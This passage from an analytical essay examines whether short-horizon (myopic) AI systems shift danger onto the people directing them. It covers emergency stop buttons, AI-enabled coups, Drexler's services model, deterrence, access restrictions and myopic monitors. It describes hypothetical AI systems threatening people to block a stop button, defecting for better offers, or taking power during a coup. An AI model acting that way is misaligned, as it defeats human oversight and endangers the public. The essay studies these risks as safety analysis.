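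But a patient director would spoil this strategy by ordering more fuel on the first day. The director could also give the system points for keeping the tank full, so that it guarded its supplies without considering next week. In either case the director plans ahead for the system, so its short-sightedness protects opponents much less.

A short horizon helps any opponent of the system who can wait, including some we would not want to help. For example, the 24-hour system might be guarding a hospital's computers against criminals preparing an attack that takes a month.

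The same is true of another of Holtman's designs, which has an emergency stop button. The system chooses its actions as if the button had no effect, so it has no direct reason to stop people from pressing it. Holtman warns that it might still have indirect reasons, for example if it could get more done by threatening people and needed to block the button first. A working button protects people from the system, but it protects them from the director only if someone else can press it. Holtman recommends several independent safety mechanisms and layers of oversight, since none can reduce the risk to zero. When the danger may come from the director, it makes sense for different people to control the layers.

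### Seizing power with fewer people

Large plots have usually needed many people's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work that soldiers and officials might refuse to do.

Suppose a leader needs 1,000 people to carry out an illegal order, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and making the order public. At least one will almost certainly do so. If AI systems replace 990 of them, the chance falls to about 10%. The real difference could be smaller, because people's decisions aren't independent: they often obey when they see others obeying. But the leader would also have fewer people to persuade and pay.

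Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to join it, and replacing them with obedient AI systems would remove this check whether the systems were myopic or far-sighted. Myopia itself removes only one reason to refuse, the fear of later consequences. Some soldiers refuse because they think the coup is wrong, but others are afraid that it will fail and that a court will punish them next year. The prospect of punishment next year wouldn't deter a myopic system, so developers would have to train it to refuse or arrange for an immediate penalty.

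One comment in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a leader who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power for themselves. The leader would have to trust the systems with the job, and couldn't easily use people to control them at the same time. The comment adds that if the systems did hand the country to the leader, that would suggest alignment was working.

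A myopic system that doesn't care about next year has little reason to keep the country for itself, so a failed or abandoned coup is less likely to end with AI in charge. But the leader knows this too, and so loses a good reason not to attempt a coup. How much this matters depends on whether ambitious leaders worry that AI systems will betray them, since a leader who already trusts the systems completely won't be encouraged by their myopia.

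Myopic systems could still abandon the leader for a better immediate offer, as they could any recruiter. That would be a serious problem for the leader during the coup, when rivals might still be able to affect the systems' scores. Afterwards, a leader who controlled the data centres could stop rivals from doing so.

### Earlier proposals for safe tools

The idea that a safe tool can still be dangerous in the wrong hands is older than the debate about myopia. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed it in 2012 when writing about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle with no ambitions might give an honest answer to someone who wants to build a weapon.

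In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services rather than a single agent with goals. One service might design a circuit and another translate a contract, with neither pursuing anything beyond its task. He objected that researchers had usually imagined superintelligence as a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers.

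But an orchestrator could set such services to work on a single plan for years, and it would hold the long-range aim even if none of the services did. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler writes that he meant to add to existing concerns about agents, not dismiss them. Under his model, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. So a director can recreate the first risk by assembling an agent from safe parts, and that agent could then become a director itself.

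*Drexler on AI Risk*, a viewer's account of one of his talks, reports Drexler's opinion that powerful actors in a world of AI services won't try to take over, because they run a serious risk of being stopped and ending up worse off. Suppose an actor gains 100 from a successful takeover and loses 50 from a failed one. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in three, and rivals with similar AI services can keep it below that.

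This depends on what the actor has to lose. A president who expects to go to prison after the next election may already face the loss of 50. A failed takeover would make things no worse, so even a small chance of success would be enough to justify an attempt. It also depends on whether rivals find out in time, which is harder if the plan consists of ordinary-looking tasks.

### When the danger becomes smaller or larger

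If the danger moves from a myopic system to a patient person directing it, the law can deter that person with punishment that comes much later, because they care about the future. Suppose a crime carries a penalty of 1,000, the chance of conviction is 30%, and the penalty would come after ten rounds. The expected penalty, discounted to the present, is about 180 for a director with a discount factor of 0.95 and zero for a myopic system. Barak and Edelman list deterrence among the traditional ways to prevent bad behaviour, and remark that AI safety research has concentrated on giving systems good values instead.

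Punishing the person who directs the system works only if investigators can find that person and a court can try them. A spy in another country may be safe from prosecution, and a head of government may control the prosecutors. The apparent director might also not be the real one. Kosoy pointed out that an AI system could use a person as a front, and thought plenty of people would volunteer if doing so quickly brought them wealth and status. The volunteers would be the short-sighted recruits, and punishing them would leave the real director free to find more.

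Restricting access to the systems reduces some dangers and increases others. Access should be narrow when a single user could cause the harm, such as by releasing a dangerous virus. If each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such a harm in a given year, the yearly risk is about 1% with 1,000 users and about 63% with 100,000.

Unlike releasing a virus, a takeover requires the director to overpower everyone else. Other organisations can resist if they have similar systems, but they may be helpless if only the director has one, however carefully the developers chose who got access. A company that restricts its best model to a few trusted customers therefore lowers the risk of a virus but may raise the risk of a coup, especially if the company is one of the few with full access. Developers could partly avoid this by restricting only the most dangerous abilities and sharing defensive tools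 widely, though many abilities are useful for both attack and defence.

Openly released models better equip rivals, but nobody can withdraw them from someone directing them who turns out to be dangerous. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can cut off a customer and examine the records, but no outsider can do the same to the developer's own leaders.

Barak and Edelman suggest using short-term systems to monitor other AI systems, including ones that people direct. But a myopic monitor would not constrain a director who also decided how the monitor was scored.
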